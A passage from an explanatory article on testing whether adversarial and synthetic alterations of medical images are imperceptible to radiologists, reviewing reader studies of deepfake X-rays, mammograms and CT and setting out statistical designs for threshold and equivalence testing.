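A 2026 study of synthetic X-rays separated the two conditions with more readers. Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues recruited 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries, according to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*. One set of images mixed real X-rays of several body parts with synthetic ones from GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The other mixed real chest X-rays with synthetic ones from RoentGen, an open-source Stanford generator. Radiology Business' *Both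 radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays* reports that the radiologists rated image quality and gave diagnoses before they learned that some of the images were synthetic.

Seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) spotted the fakes before the warning, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Des radios générées par IA bien difficiles à repérer*. The other 10 raised no suspicion, even though half the images in the set were synthetic. A single fake among a day's genuine X-rays would presumably attract even less attention. After the warning, the radiologists sorted 70% to 75% of the images correctly. That figure is a share of images, while the 41% is a share of readers, so the difference between them doesn't measure the warning's effect.

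JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that experience didn't help the radiologists detect the fakes. Similarly, in the mammography study, the best reader had seven years' experience, and the one with 14 years caught the fewest fakes before the lesson. GPT-4o, which had made some of the images, sorted 85% of them correctly, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Warning every radiologist all the time would not be a practical defence. If one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, and every radiologist performed as well as Reader 4 did before the lesson (catching 71% of fakes and doubting 6% of genuine images), they would query about 845 genuine mammograms for every fake they caught. They would soon learn to ignore their suspicions and perform much as if they had not been warned. Results from warned readers are more relevant to an auditor who has a specific reason to doubt a batch of images.

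Warned readers are still useful in research because they make the test harder. If alert specialists can't find the fakes, unsuspecting ones are unlikely to. But when alert specialists do find an alteration, that doesn't show unsuspecting ones would notice it. The radiologists who detected the grid pattern in the larger mammograms were looking for artefacts and might have overlooked it on a normal working day.

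### Large changes that look natural

The CT and synthetic X-ray results suggest that doctors' suspicion depends little on the size of a pixel change. Healthy lung is mostly air and measures roughly −800 Hounsfield units, while a solid nodule is near 0. In a lung window 1,500 units wide, inserting a nodule therefore changes the pixels at its centre by about 136 grey levels. That is more than 50 times the change that Bortsova and colleagues could see when altered chest X-rays were placed beside the originals. Yet radiologists who had not been warned accepted the nodules in *CT-GAN* as real, because lungs can contain nodules and these had plausible shapes and textures.

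A reader's suspicion depends on whether a patient and a scanner could have produced the image. Two genuine chest X-rays of the same person, taken a minute apart, will differ at nearly every pixel because the person has breathed and moved, yet neither looks doctored. A regular grid across a breast looks wrong even when it is faint, because tissue doesn't grow in a grid. Readers may also distrust unaltered images. In the test described earlier, in which all 100 mammograms were genuine, the least experienced reader recruited by Zhou and colleagues accepted only 53.

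Any perturbation budget large enough to allow the nodule also allows the grid, because the nodule changes individual pixels far more than the grid does. A limit on mean SSIM might allow the nodule and exclude the grid, but only because averaging dilutes the effect of any small patch, even an obvious white square.

Researchers who make entirely synthetic medical images for training AI can't use full-reference metrics, because there are no originals to compare them with. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of such images. Of these, 101 reported an automated measure of image quality, but only 50 included evidence from human readers.

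### Diagnoses from attacked images

Testing for *no change in the reading* requires comparing what a doctor concludes from the original image and from the altered version. Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) made that comparison with one pathologist in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*. They attacked a network that detects tumours in small patches of breast tissue, and chose 20 tumour patches that the network classified correctly before the attack but missed after it. The pathologist, who did not know the dataset's labels, labelled both the originals and the altered versions. A patch counted as positive if it contained at least five tumour cells.

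Each image appeared in two sets. In one set, the pathologist identified 17 of the 20 originals and 18 of the altered patches as tumour. In the other, the pathologist identified 18 of each. The network, by design, got all the altered patches wrong. The second set provides a control that most of these studies lack. The pathologist's score on the same originals differed by one between sets, as much as the largest difference between originals and altered patches.

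More labels may have changed than these totals suggest. In one set, the pathologist missed three original patches and two altered ones. If the two altered patches were not versions of the same three originals, five of the 20 labels changed. The test also contained no tumour-free patches, so someone who called every patch a tumour would have scored 20 out of 20 throughout, and the test can't show whether the perturbation makes healthy tissue look diseased.

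Foote and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible to trained pathologists. That may well be true of the smallest perturbations, since their attacks worked even when no pixel could change by more than half a grey level. But they never asked the pathologist to look for a difference, and a pathologist can count five tumour cells even when the image has visible grain.

The chest X-ray study by Pal and colleagues also relied on a single clinician, which they list as a limitation. As reported earlier, the clinician's interpretation changed much more often in the task with many diseases than in the single-disease task. The study's mean SSIM of 0.908 is an average across both tasks, so it doesn't show this difference. Of the attacked images, the clinician read only those made with the study's own attack. It would have been useful to know whether the clinician's interpretation changed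 more often with the FGSM images, which had conspicuous noise and a mean SSIM of 0.516. A radiologist might easily read those images despite the noise, in which case the much lower SSIM would have no diagnostic meaning.

An attacker who edits the anatomy usually aims to change the doctor's reading. Becker and colleagues scored their radiologists against each image's original label, so a successful attack should lower the AUC. In the larger mammograms, the AUC fell from 0.77–0.84 on the originals to 0.59–0.69 on the modified images. The effect was substantial but incomplete. If the edits had looked as convincing as real cancers and real healthy tissue, the radiologists would have judged the images by their new appearance, and the AUC would have dropped to around 0.2.

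The same radiologists could nearly always tell that these images were modified, but the attack still impaired their diagnoses. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram was altered still does not know what it showed before. In the first test, too, only one radiologist noticed any modifications, and that radiologist's AUC for cancer fell from 0.85 to 0.63. The other two seemed unaffected, but their AUCs were only 0.75 and 0.67 on the shrunken originals, so they had less room to fall.

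JUCM reports that the radiologists' diagnostic accuracy was about 92% on both the real and the synthetic X-rays, so the synthetic images conveyed their intended findings about as clearly as the real ones did. However, the synthetic X-rays were not altered versions of original images, so this result doesn't test whether an alteration leaves a patient's diagnosis unchanged.

### Blurred mammograms

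The most careful experiment on diagnosis used blurred images rather than attacked ones. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) tested whether radiologists and neural networks use the same features to find breast cancer. They blurred mammograms to remove fine detail and measured how much the radiologists and the networks each depended on it. Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion.

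The blur had nine levels, from none to severe. If f is the number of light-dark cycles per millimetre in a pattern, the filter multiplies the pattern's strength by

exp(−f² / 2f₀²),

where f₀ is the cut-off. With a cut-off of one cycle per millimetre, a pattern that repeats every millimetre keeps 61% of its strength, and one that repeats every half millimetre keeps 14%. The researchers expressed each level as the wavelength at the cut-off, from 0.17 mm for the mildest blur to 4 mm for the most severe.

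Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at a randomly chosen level, so nobody could remember a sharper version. To compare the levels, Makino and colleagues modelled the probability that a radiologist calls a breast malignant as

σ(b + μ + γ + ν),

where σ converts any number into a probability. The term b is a baseline for the type of lesion, μ is specific to the case, and ν is the radiologist's own tendency with that type of lesion. The remaining term, γ, is the effect of a given level of blur on a given type of lesion. An exam that is hard to read or a radiologist who rarely recalls patients should therefore not distort the estimate of what the blur did.

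Blur made the radiologists worse at detecting microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can indicate cancer, but even severe blur had almost no effect on how they read soft-tissue lesions such as masses. Earlier research had found that radiologists can see simulated motion blur from about 0.4 mm, and five of the eight blur levels were at least that strong. Motion blur differs slightly from this filter, but most of the levels were probably visible. A visible change can therefore impair the reading of one kind of cancer with little effect on the reading of another.

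When the researchers pooled the two kinds of lesion, radiologists and networks seemed to respond to blur in much the same way. An attack study that reports only the overall share of unchanged diagnoses could likewise hide an effect on one kind of lesion. If it tests 95 masses and five clusters of microcalcifications, the attack could change the diagnosis for every cluster and still leave 95% of diagnoses unchanged.

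Random assignment and unblurred exams make this design much stronger than a before-and-after comparison by one doctor, but only 62 of the 1,440 breasts were malignant. Of these, 26 had microcalcifications and 30 could be used in the soft-tissue lesion analysis. Each was read ten times, with the readings spread over nine blur levels, so each level had roughly 29 readings for microcalcifications and 33 for soft-tissue lesions. A moderate effect of blur on soft-tissue readings could therefore have gone undetected.

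Unlike the radiologists, the networks got worse at detecting soft-tissue lesions when the images were blurred. Much of the fine detail the networks relied on lay outside the areas that seven radiologists had marked as most suspicious. This may help explain how an attack can change an AI's answer but not a doctor's, since the attacker can alter detail that the network uses and the doctor ignores. Training the networks on blurred images largely removed the drop in detection, so they had not needed the fine detail to find soft-tissue lesions.

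The study reports no SSIM, but the score would poorly predict which readings got worse. On a mammogram of 3,328 × 2,560 pixels, each 0.07 mm wide, a cluster of microcalcifications 1 cm across covers about 0.2% of the image. Blurring the cluster away would barely affect the mean SSIM, which would depend almost entirely on how the blur changed the rest of the image.

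## How to test an imperceptibility limit with human readers

To call every change below some limit imperceptible, a researcher has to show changes of about that size to people who read scans for a living. The three claims need different tests, so the researcher first has to choose which claim to test.

### Choosing the task

For *no visible difference*, readers compare the altered image with the original. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes the flicker test of ISO/IEC 29170-2, an international standard for judging near-perfect image compression. The viewer sees two pictures side by side. One is the original, and the other alternates between the original and the altered version several times a second. The viewer has to pick the one that stays still. In an ordinary side-by-side comparison, viewers have to search both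 pictures and remember each detail as they look from one to the other. A small earlier experiment by the same group found the flicker test about twice as sensitive as side-by-side comparison, although the flicker viewers were in a laboratory and the others worked online. Kim and colleagues also found direct alternation the most sensitive method for CT images.

A test of *no sign of tampering* should show readers one image at a time and have them label it altered or unaltered. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) recommends single presentation when people would meet only one version in real life. Its example is a guitar recording made with either a real amplifier or a digital imitation, since listeners rarely hear the same passage both ways. A radiologist reading a scan likewise has only one version of it. The test set should still include both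 the original and the altered version of every scan.

To test for *no change in the reading*, radiologists diagnose both versions of each scan. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that studies often leave at least a month between two readings of the same case so that readers don't remember their first answer. Some of the second readings should be of the untouched original, to measure how often radiologists change their diagnosis without an attack. Suppose they do so in 10% of cases and the attack adds nothing. A study then needs about 445 second readings of untouched scans and 445 of altered ones to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 5 percentage points or more, assuming all the readings are independent.

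### Readers, images and display

The readers should be specialists who normally read that kind of scan, and none of them should have worked on the attack. Whether to warn them that images may be altered depends on the threat model. A forced choice between an original and an altered image can only test warned readers, because they learn from the instructions that one of the two is altered.

The images should come from many patients, both healthy and diseased, and include smooth, low-noise areas, where grain shows most. The attack should succeed on every image used. Some scans may need larger, more visible changes to alter the model's output, so a random sample of attempts could understate how visible successful attacks are. Readers should see the file that the model receives, after rounding to whole grey levels, because rounding can erase a very small perturbation.

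The study should use monitors calibrated to the DICOM greyscale standard. *DICOM PS3.14 2024c* (2024), from the US National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), defines 1,023 brightness levels, each just noticeably brighter than the last for a standard target, and accounts for room light reflected by the screen. The monitor that Nam and colleagues used ran from 1.5 to 408 candelas per square metre, which covers about 590 levels by the standard's formula. If 256 greys were spread evenly over those levels, neighbouring greys would be 2.3 levels apart, so a reader could in principle see a change of one grey on an even field. A dim screen, or one that reflects a lamp, covers fewer levels and may hide the same change.

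Readers should also be free to change the window and to zoom, neither of which Nam and colleagues allowed. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for testing compression, JPEG AIC-3, that doubles the size of each image and doubles every pixel difference before making the images flicker. Radiologists amplify differences in a similar way when they narrow the window. The software should record each reader's settings, because the result doesn't cover narrow windows if nobody used them.

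A test that amplifies distortions more than a radiologist can is stricter than the claim it is meant to check. Men and colleagues warn that a distortion that measures 1.5 just-noticeable differences in a plain comparison may measure as much as 3 in an amplified one. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore want anyone who reports a threshold to state the viewing conditions.

### Controls

Pairs in which neither image is altered show how often readers report a difference that isn't there. This rate matters most when readers answer "same" or "different". The original in each pair should pass through the same software as the altered version, with the perturbation set to zero. Otherwise readers may detect a difference in file format or loading time.

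Another control is to shuffle the attack's pixel changes, which keeps the noise the same size but rearranges it. Bortsova and colleagues shuffled their perturbations to test the classifier, and the same shuffled versions could be used to test visibility. If readers notice the attack more often than its shuffled version, the arrangement of the pixel changes affects visibility, which no Lp norm or PSNR limit can account for. Shuffling can also move changes from the lungs into the black border, or the reverse, so a second version should shuffle them only within the anatomy.

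The test also needs some changes that readers ought to see, such as noise of 10 grey levels on smooth tissue. If radiologists miss these as well as the faint attack, the likely explanation is a poor monitor or tired readers.

### Forced choices and the sensitivity index

In a forced choice, the reader has to pick the altered image from two and cannot answer "I see no difference". A reader who notices nothing will be right half the time. If the reader sees the change on a share q of trials and guesses on the rest, the expected share of correct answers is

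q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

If a reader who doesn't see the change guesses correctly half the time, a change seen in half of trials, the usual just-noticeable difference, gives a score of 75% correct. A score of 55% means the reader sees the change in 10% of trials.

Forced choices largely remove the effect of caution. When people judge single images, a suspicious reader catches more fakes simply by calling more images fake. Düvel and Kopiez explain how to separate suspicion from skill with the sensitivity index,

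d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of altered images that the reader calls altered, F is the share of unaltered images that the reader calls altered, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The reader's bias is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

which is positive for a reader who is reluctant to call an image altered.

In the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, Reader 1 caught 29% of the fakes before the lesson and failed to accept 6% of the genuine images. Counting those as false alarms gives a d′ of 1.00. Reader 5 caught 44% but failed to accept 39%, which gives a d′ of 0.13.

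With a d′ of 1, an unbiased reader gets 69% of single images right but 76% of forced choices, because comparing two images directly gives the reader more information. So a score of 60% on single images is stronger evidence of a visible change than 60% in a forced choice.

To test whether readers do better than chance on single images, Düvel and Kopiez prefer a McNemar test on pairs of answers. They advise against averaging each reader's d′ and running a t-test, which they say is common. Each pair consists of a reader's answers to the two versions of a scan. A reader who gives the same answer to both hasn't distinguished them, so only pairs with different answers count. The test compares how many of these pairs the reader got the right way round with how many the reader reversed. If readers give different answers to 40% of pairs and get twice as many of those right as reversed, a study needs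 134 to 149 pairs, depending on the method of calculation, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Finding the threshold with fewer trials

To set a limit, researchers need to know how strong a change must be before readers can see it. Showing every strength equally often wastes many trials on changes that everyone or nobody sees. Adaptive procedures such as QUEST instead choose each strength based on the reader's answers so far. King Smith (1994) describes the basic method, which calculates the most likely threshold after every trial, shows a change of that strength next, and reports the most likely threshold after the last trial.

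For example, suppose a reader's threshold is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 8 grey levels, and the first forced choice shows a change of 4. Assume the reader would answer correctly 95% of the time if the threshold is 2, 75% if it is 4 and 55% if it is 8. After a correct answer, the probabilities of the three thresholds become 42%, 33% and 24%. After a wrong answer, they become 7%, 33% and 60%. A wrong answer shifts the estimate more because a reader with a low threshold would rarely make that mistake. The next trial would show a change of 2 grey levels after a correct answer and 8 after a wrong one.

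Newer procedures are more efficient. In *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of observers answering 60 to 120 trials. After 60 trials, the best two procedures, psi-marginal and a variant of it, were 11 times more accurate than showing a fixed set of strengths. Even after 120 trials, the middle half of these two procedures' estimates spanned about 15% of the true threshold. Nam and colleagues used only 25 trials per image, so their threshold for any one reader and image was probably rough.

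In these simulations, the typical threshold error exceeded 4,000% when the procedures wrongly assumed that detection rises steadily with strength. The simulated task was depth perception, in which very large differences between the eyes' views become hard to use. Adding more of the same noise should rarely make it harder to detect, but PGD calculates a new pattern for each budget, and the pattern at 4 grey levels could be better hidden than the one at 3. Researchers can avoid this during a threshold test by scaling a single pattern up and down. They then have to check the limit on attacks calculated at that strength, because readers would encounter those attacks.

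Chopin and colleagues also measured how often each procedure gives a plausible threshold to someone who answers at random. Under the usual assumption that detection rises with strength, this happened in at most 1.1% of simulations. A real study can also include easy trials, since a radiologist who misses an obvious change may not be paying attention. The rules for excluding such readers should be set before the study begins.

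### Why "no significant difference" is not proof

Suppose a radiologist makes 20 forced choices and gets 10 right. This is the score expected from guessing, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%, and a reader with a true rate of 73% sees the change in nearly half of all trials. The result does not differ significantly from chance, but the experiment was too small to detect anything except a very obvious change.

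Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give the example of a study that compared two kinds of MRI for finding tears in the aorta. Five radiologists had an average AUC of 0.941 with the first and 0.897 with the second. The p-value was 0.0517, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But the confidence interval for the difference ran from practically zero to 0.088 in favour of the first, so the result does not show that the two methods are equivalent.

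Radiology studies often claim that two methods are equivalent without showing it. *Unfounded conclusions of equivalence in diagnostic accuracy studies* (May, Guillerman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed abstracts from a 2016 meeting on paediatric radiology. Of 112 comparison studies, 36 claimed without justification that two methods were equivalent or similar. None of the 112 had a design that could test equivalence.

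Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test requires researchers to show that any effect is negligible. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, the largest effect they are willing to ignore. They can claim equivalence only if the confidence interval for the effect lies entirely within that margin. A small study fails this test because its interval is too wide, whereas in an ordinary significance test a small study makes it easier to report "no difference".

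For forced choices, the margin might be 55% correct. If readers are truly guessing, the number of independent trials needed to rule out 55%, with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false claim, is about

[(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.5 / 0.05]² = 618,

or roughly 620. The 1.645 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.842 from the 80% power, and the 0.05 is the distance from 50% to the margin. With 620 trials, readers could get at most about 320 right for the claim to succeed. Because the distance is squared, ruling out 60% takes only about 155 trials, but ruling out 52% takes nearly 3,900. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, which compared AI with human readers using a preset margin of 5 percentage points, allowed a risk of only 2.5%. By that stricter standard, 620 trials become about 785.

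The margin depends on how many images the attacker sends. If readers score 55%, an attacker has only a 12% chance of getting all 20 of 20 altered scans past a reader who has the originals.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeated answers from one person are not. Some radiologists have sharper eyes, so one correct answer makes that reader's next one slightly more likely to be correct. If each of R readers makes m choices and the correlation between answers from the same reader is ρ, the trials are worth

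R × m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 10 readers, 100 choices each and a correlation of 0.02, the 1,000 trials are worth 1,000/2.98, or about 336. A correlation of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it means that the readers' true scores differ with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

If a reader's answers are correlated at 0.02, they are worth at most 1/0.02 = 50 independent answers, so 10 readers can't provide the equivalent of 620 independent answers however many choices they make. At 100 choices each, the study needs 19 readers, or 21 if they all see the same 100 pairs and answers about the same pair are also correlated at 0.02. The correlation would be zero if nobody could see any difference, but the sample size can't be based on that assumption because it is what the study is meant to prove.

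An average can also hide one very good reader. If nine radiologists guess and the tenth is right every time, the average is 55%. The tenth can see the change, so the study should report every reader's score along with the average.

### A test with 640 ratings

*Validation of a Low Dose Simulation Technique for Computed Tomography Images* is a useful model from outside the attack literature. In this 2014 study, Muenzel, Koehler and colleagues tested software that adds noise to a CT scan to imitate a lower radiation dose. They scanned an anaesthetised pig at six doses, simulated the five lower doses from the highest one, and mixed 80 real images with 80 simulated ones. Four radiologists saw the images one at a time in random order and labelled each as original or simulated. They got 323 of 640 right, or 50.5%.

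| Radiologist | Simulated images called simulated | Originals called simulated | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 of 80 | 43 of 80 | 46.9% | −0.16 |
| 2 | 42 of 80 | 45 of 80 | 48.1% | −0.09 |
| 3 | 41 of 80 | 38 of 80 | 51.9% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 42 of 80 | 34 of 80 | 55.0% | 0.25 |

Much of this design would suit an attack study. Half the images were genuine, the readers were radiologists, the views covered lung, bone and soft tissue at suitable window settings, and the published counts let anyone recalculate the result. The agreement between readers is also informative, because if some simulated images had looked odd, several readers should have picked out the same ones. Instead, agreement was close to chance, with kappa ranging from −0.09 to 0.10 (0 means chance agreement).

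Muenzel and colleagues conclude that no difference was visually detectable, but they tested this against chance and set no equivalence margin. If all 640 ratings were independent, the 95% interval would be 46.6% to 54.3%. Treating the four radiologists as a sample of all radiologists widens it to about 45% to 56%. These intervals are fairly good evidence that radiologists could do little better than guess with these images, although the fourth radiologist's own interval is 47% to 63%.

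The images are a greater weakness than the number of ratings. They all show one pig, and the same 16 views appear at every dose, so the study can't show how the software performs on patients of different sizes or with disease. Pooling the results across doses could also hide a failure at one dose. If readers had been right 60% of the time at the lowest dose and 48% at the other four, the total would still have been about 50.5%. The test also didn't include a deliberately bad simulation, such as one with noise 20% too strong, to show that the readers could have caught a mistake.

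Even a perfect result would show only that readers found no sign of simulation, because they never compared a simulated image with its source. A direct comparison with the real low-dose scan would have been unfair, because contrast dye built up in the pig between scans and roughly doubled its liver's brightness in Hounsfield units. Attack researchers avoid this problem because they make the altered image from the original file. They can run both the single-image test and the flicker test on the same scans.

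### Comparing diagnoses

When the claim is *no change in the reading*, radiologists differ in skill and cases differ in difficulty. A multi-reader, multi-case analysis accounts for both. In the usual design, every reader judges every case in both conditions, here original and altered. Hillis and Schartz write the AUC of reader j in condition i as

θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall average, τᵢ is the effect of the condition, and Rⱼ is how much better or worse than average the reader is. The term (τR)ᵢⱼ allows the alteration to affect some readers more than others, and εᵢⱼ is the error from using a limited set of cases. These errors are correlated because an unusually hard set of cases lowers every reader's AUC.

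Researchers estimate the difference in τ between original and altered images. *Hypothesis testing in noninferiority and equivalence MRMC ROC studies* adapts the analysis to test for equivalence, by checking whether the confidence interval for this difference lies within a margin set in advance.

Extra cases reduce ε, but averaging out differences in how an alteration affects individual readers requires more readers. Based on the aortic data, Hillis and Schartz calculated how many cases a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. It would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about radiologists in general. With fewer, the conclusions apply only to the readers in the study.

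According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical multi-reader study has 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 cases with disease, and 25 to 100 without. Studies of that size can detect a large effect on diagnosis, but many would be too small to show that an attack has no effect.

AUC can also stay the same when diagnoses change in opposite directions. A study should therefore report how many diagnoses changed in each direction for each type of disease, alongside the number that changed when readers saw the original image twice.

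### Turning thresholds into a limit

Once readers have provided thresholds, researchers can calculate the metric for each image at its threshold. Suppose the average SSIM is 0.985, with a standard deviation of 0.006. If the thresholds follow a normal curve and the limit is set at the average, a change that scores 0.985 will be visible in about half the images, because those images need a higher score before the change disappears. Nam and colleagues set their cut-offs at the mean because they wanted the best prediction of each image's threshold.

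To cover 95% of images, the limit has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the average, at about 0.995, if the average and standard deviation are exactly right. If they are estimated from 50 images, the limit has to be about 0.997 for 95% confidence that it covers 95% of images. Both limits assume that the thresholds follow a normal curve, which they may well not, because SSIM can't exceed 1. A simple alternative without that assumption is to measure 59 images and use the strictest threshold among them, which gives the same confidence.

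A threshold set at the just-noticeable difference is also too lenient, because readers still see a change of that size half the time. A limit for imperceptible attacks should use a lower detection rate, such as 5%. Suppose halving the strength of the noise reduces detection from 50% to 16%. If detection follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale of strength, noise about a third as strong as the original reduces it to 5%. For faint noise, the gap between SSIM and 1 shrinks with the square of the strength, so a threshold of 0.985 at 50% detection would become about 0.9985 at 5%, before any allowance for differences between images. SSIM values rounded to two decimal places are too coarse to show whether images meet such a limit.

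Mohammadi and colleagues point out that existing metrics tend to saturate at high quality, so visible differences barely affect the score. Researchers can compare metrics directly by measuring how much each one's score at the visibility threshold varies between images. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.006, a limit of 0.987 would cover 95% of images. The larger spread requires a limit of 0.995, which rejects many changes that nobody would see. In an image whose threshold is 0.985, that limit allows noise only 58% as strong as the reader would tolerate. Researchers who test models only within such a strict limit may overestimate how well those models resist invisible attacks.

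Researchers should then test the limit on new images, preferably with new readers. They should generate attacks that score at the limit and repeat the forced-choice test with an equivalence margin. Attacks well below the limit would make the test too easy to pass.

A limit applies only to the type of scan and the kind of change that the readers saw. Even thick and thin CT slices needed different PSNR cut-offs for compression, so a limit for chest X-rays can't be assumed to hold for mammograms. A limit for FGSM noise also can't be assumed to hold for patches or warping.

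Researchers need to repeat the reader test if anyone later designs an attack to satisfy the metric, because the attack may make visible changes that the metric doesn't detect. The new test should use the strongest attack available and show readers the images that come closest to the limit. If readers notice the changes, a stricter limit may not be enough, since an attack can exploit the same weakness again. The researchers may need to limit how much each pixel can change or use another metric.

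### What to report

The entries on the right come from an invented study of chest X-rays.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and observer | No visible difference to a radiologist who has the original |
| Change | PGD noise of at most 1 grey level out of 255 in the saved 8-bit file |
| Images | 100 films from 100 patients, 50 with disease; the attack fooled the model on all of them |
| Readers | 22 chest radiologists from six hospitals, none involved in the research |
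| Display | DICOM-calibrated, 1 to 400 candelas per square metre, dim room, free choice of window and zoom, settings recorded |
| Task | Flicker test with forced choice, 100 pairs per reader |
| Controls | Identical pairs, noise shuffled within the lungs, noise of 10 grey levels |
| Margin, set in advance | Rule out 55% correct with a 5% risk of error |
| Result | 50.5% correct, upper bound 53.7% after allowing for repeated readers and images; every reader's score listed |
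| Metric | Lowest SSIM in the lungs, with software version, intensity range, constants and any resizing |
| Limit | Strictest of 59 thresholds at 5% detection, from films not used in the final test |
| Scope | PGD noise on adult chest X-rays; a new reader test for any attack optimised against SSIM |
| Data | All image pairs and individual answers available to other researchers |
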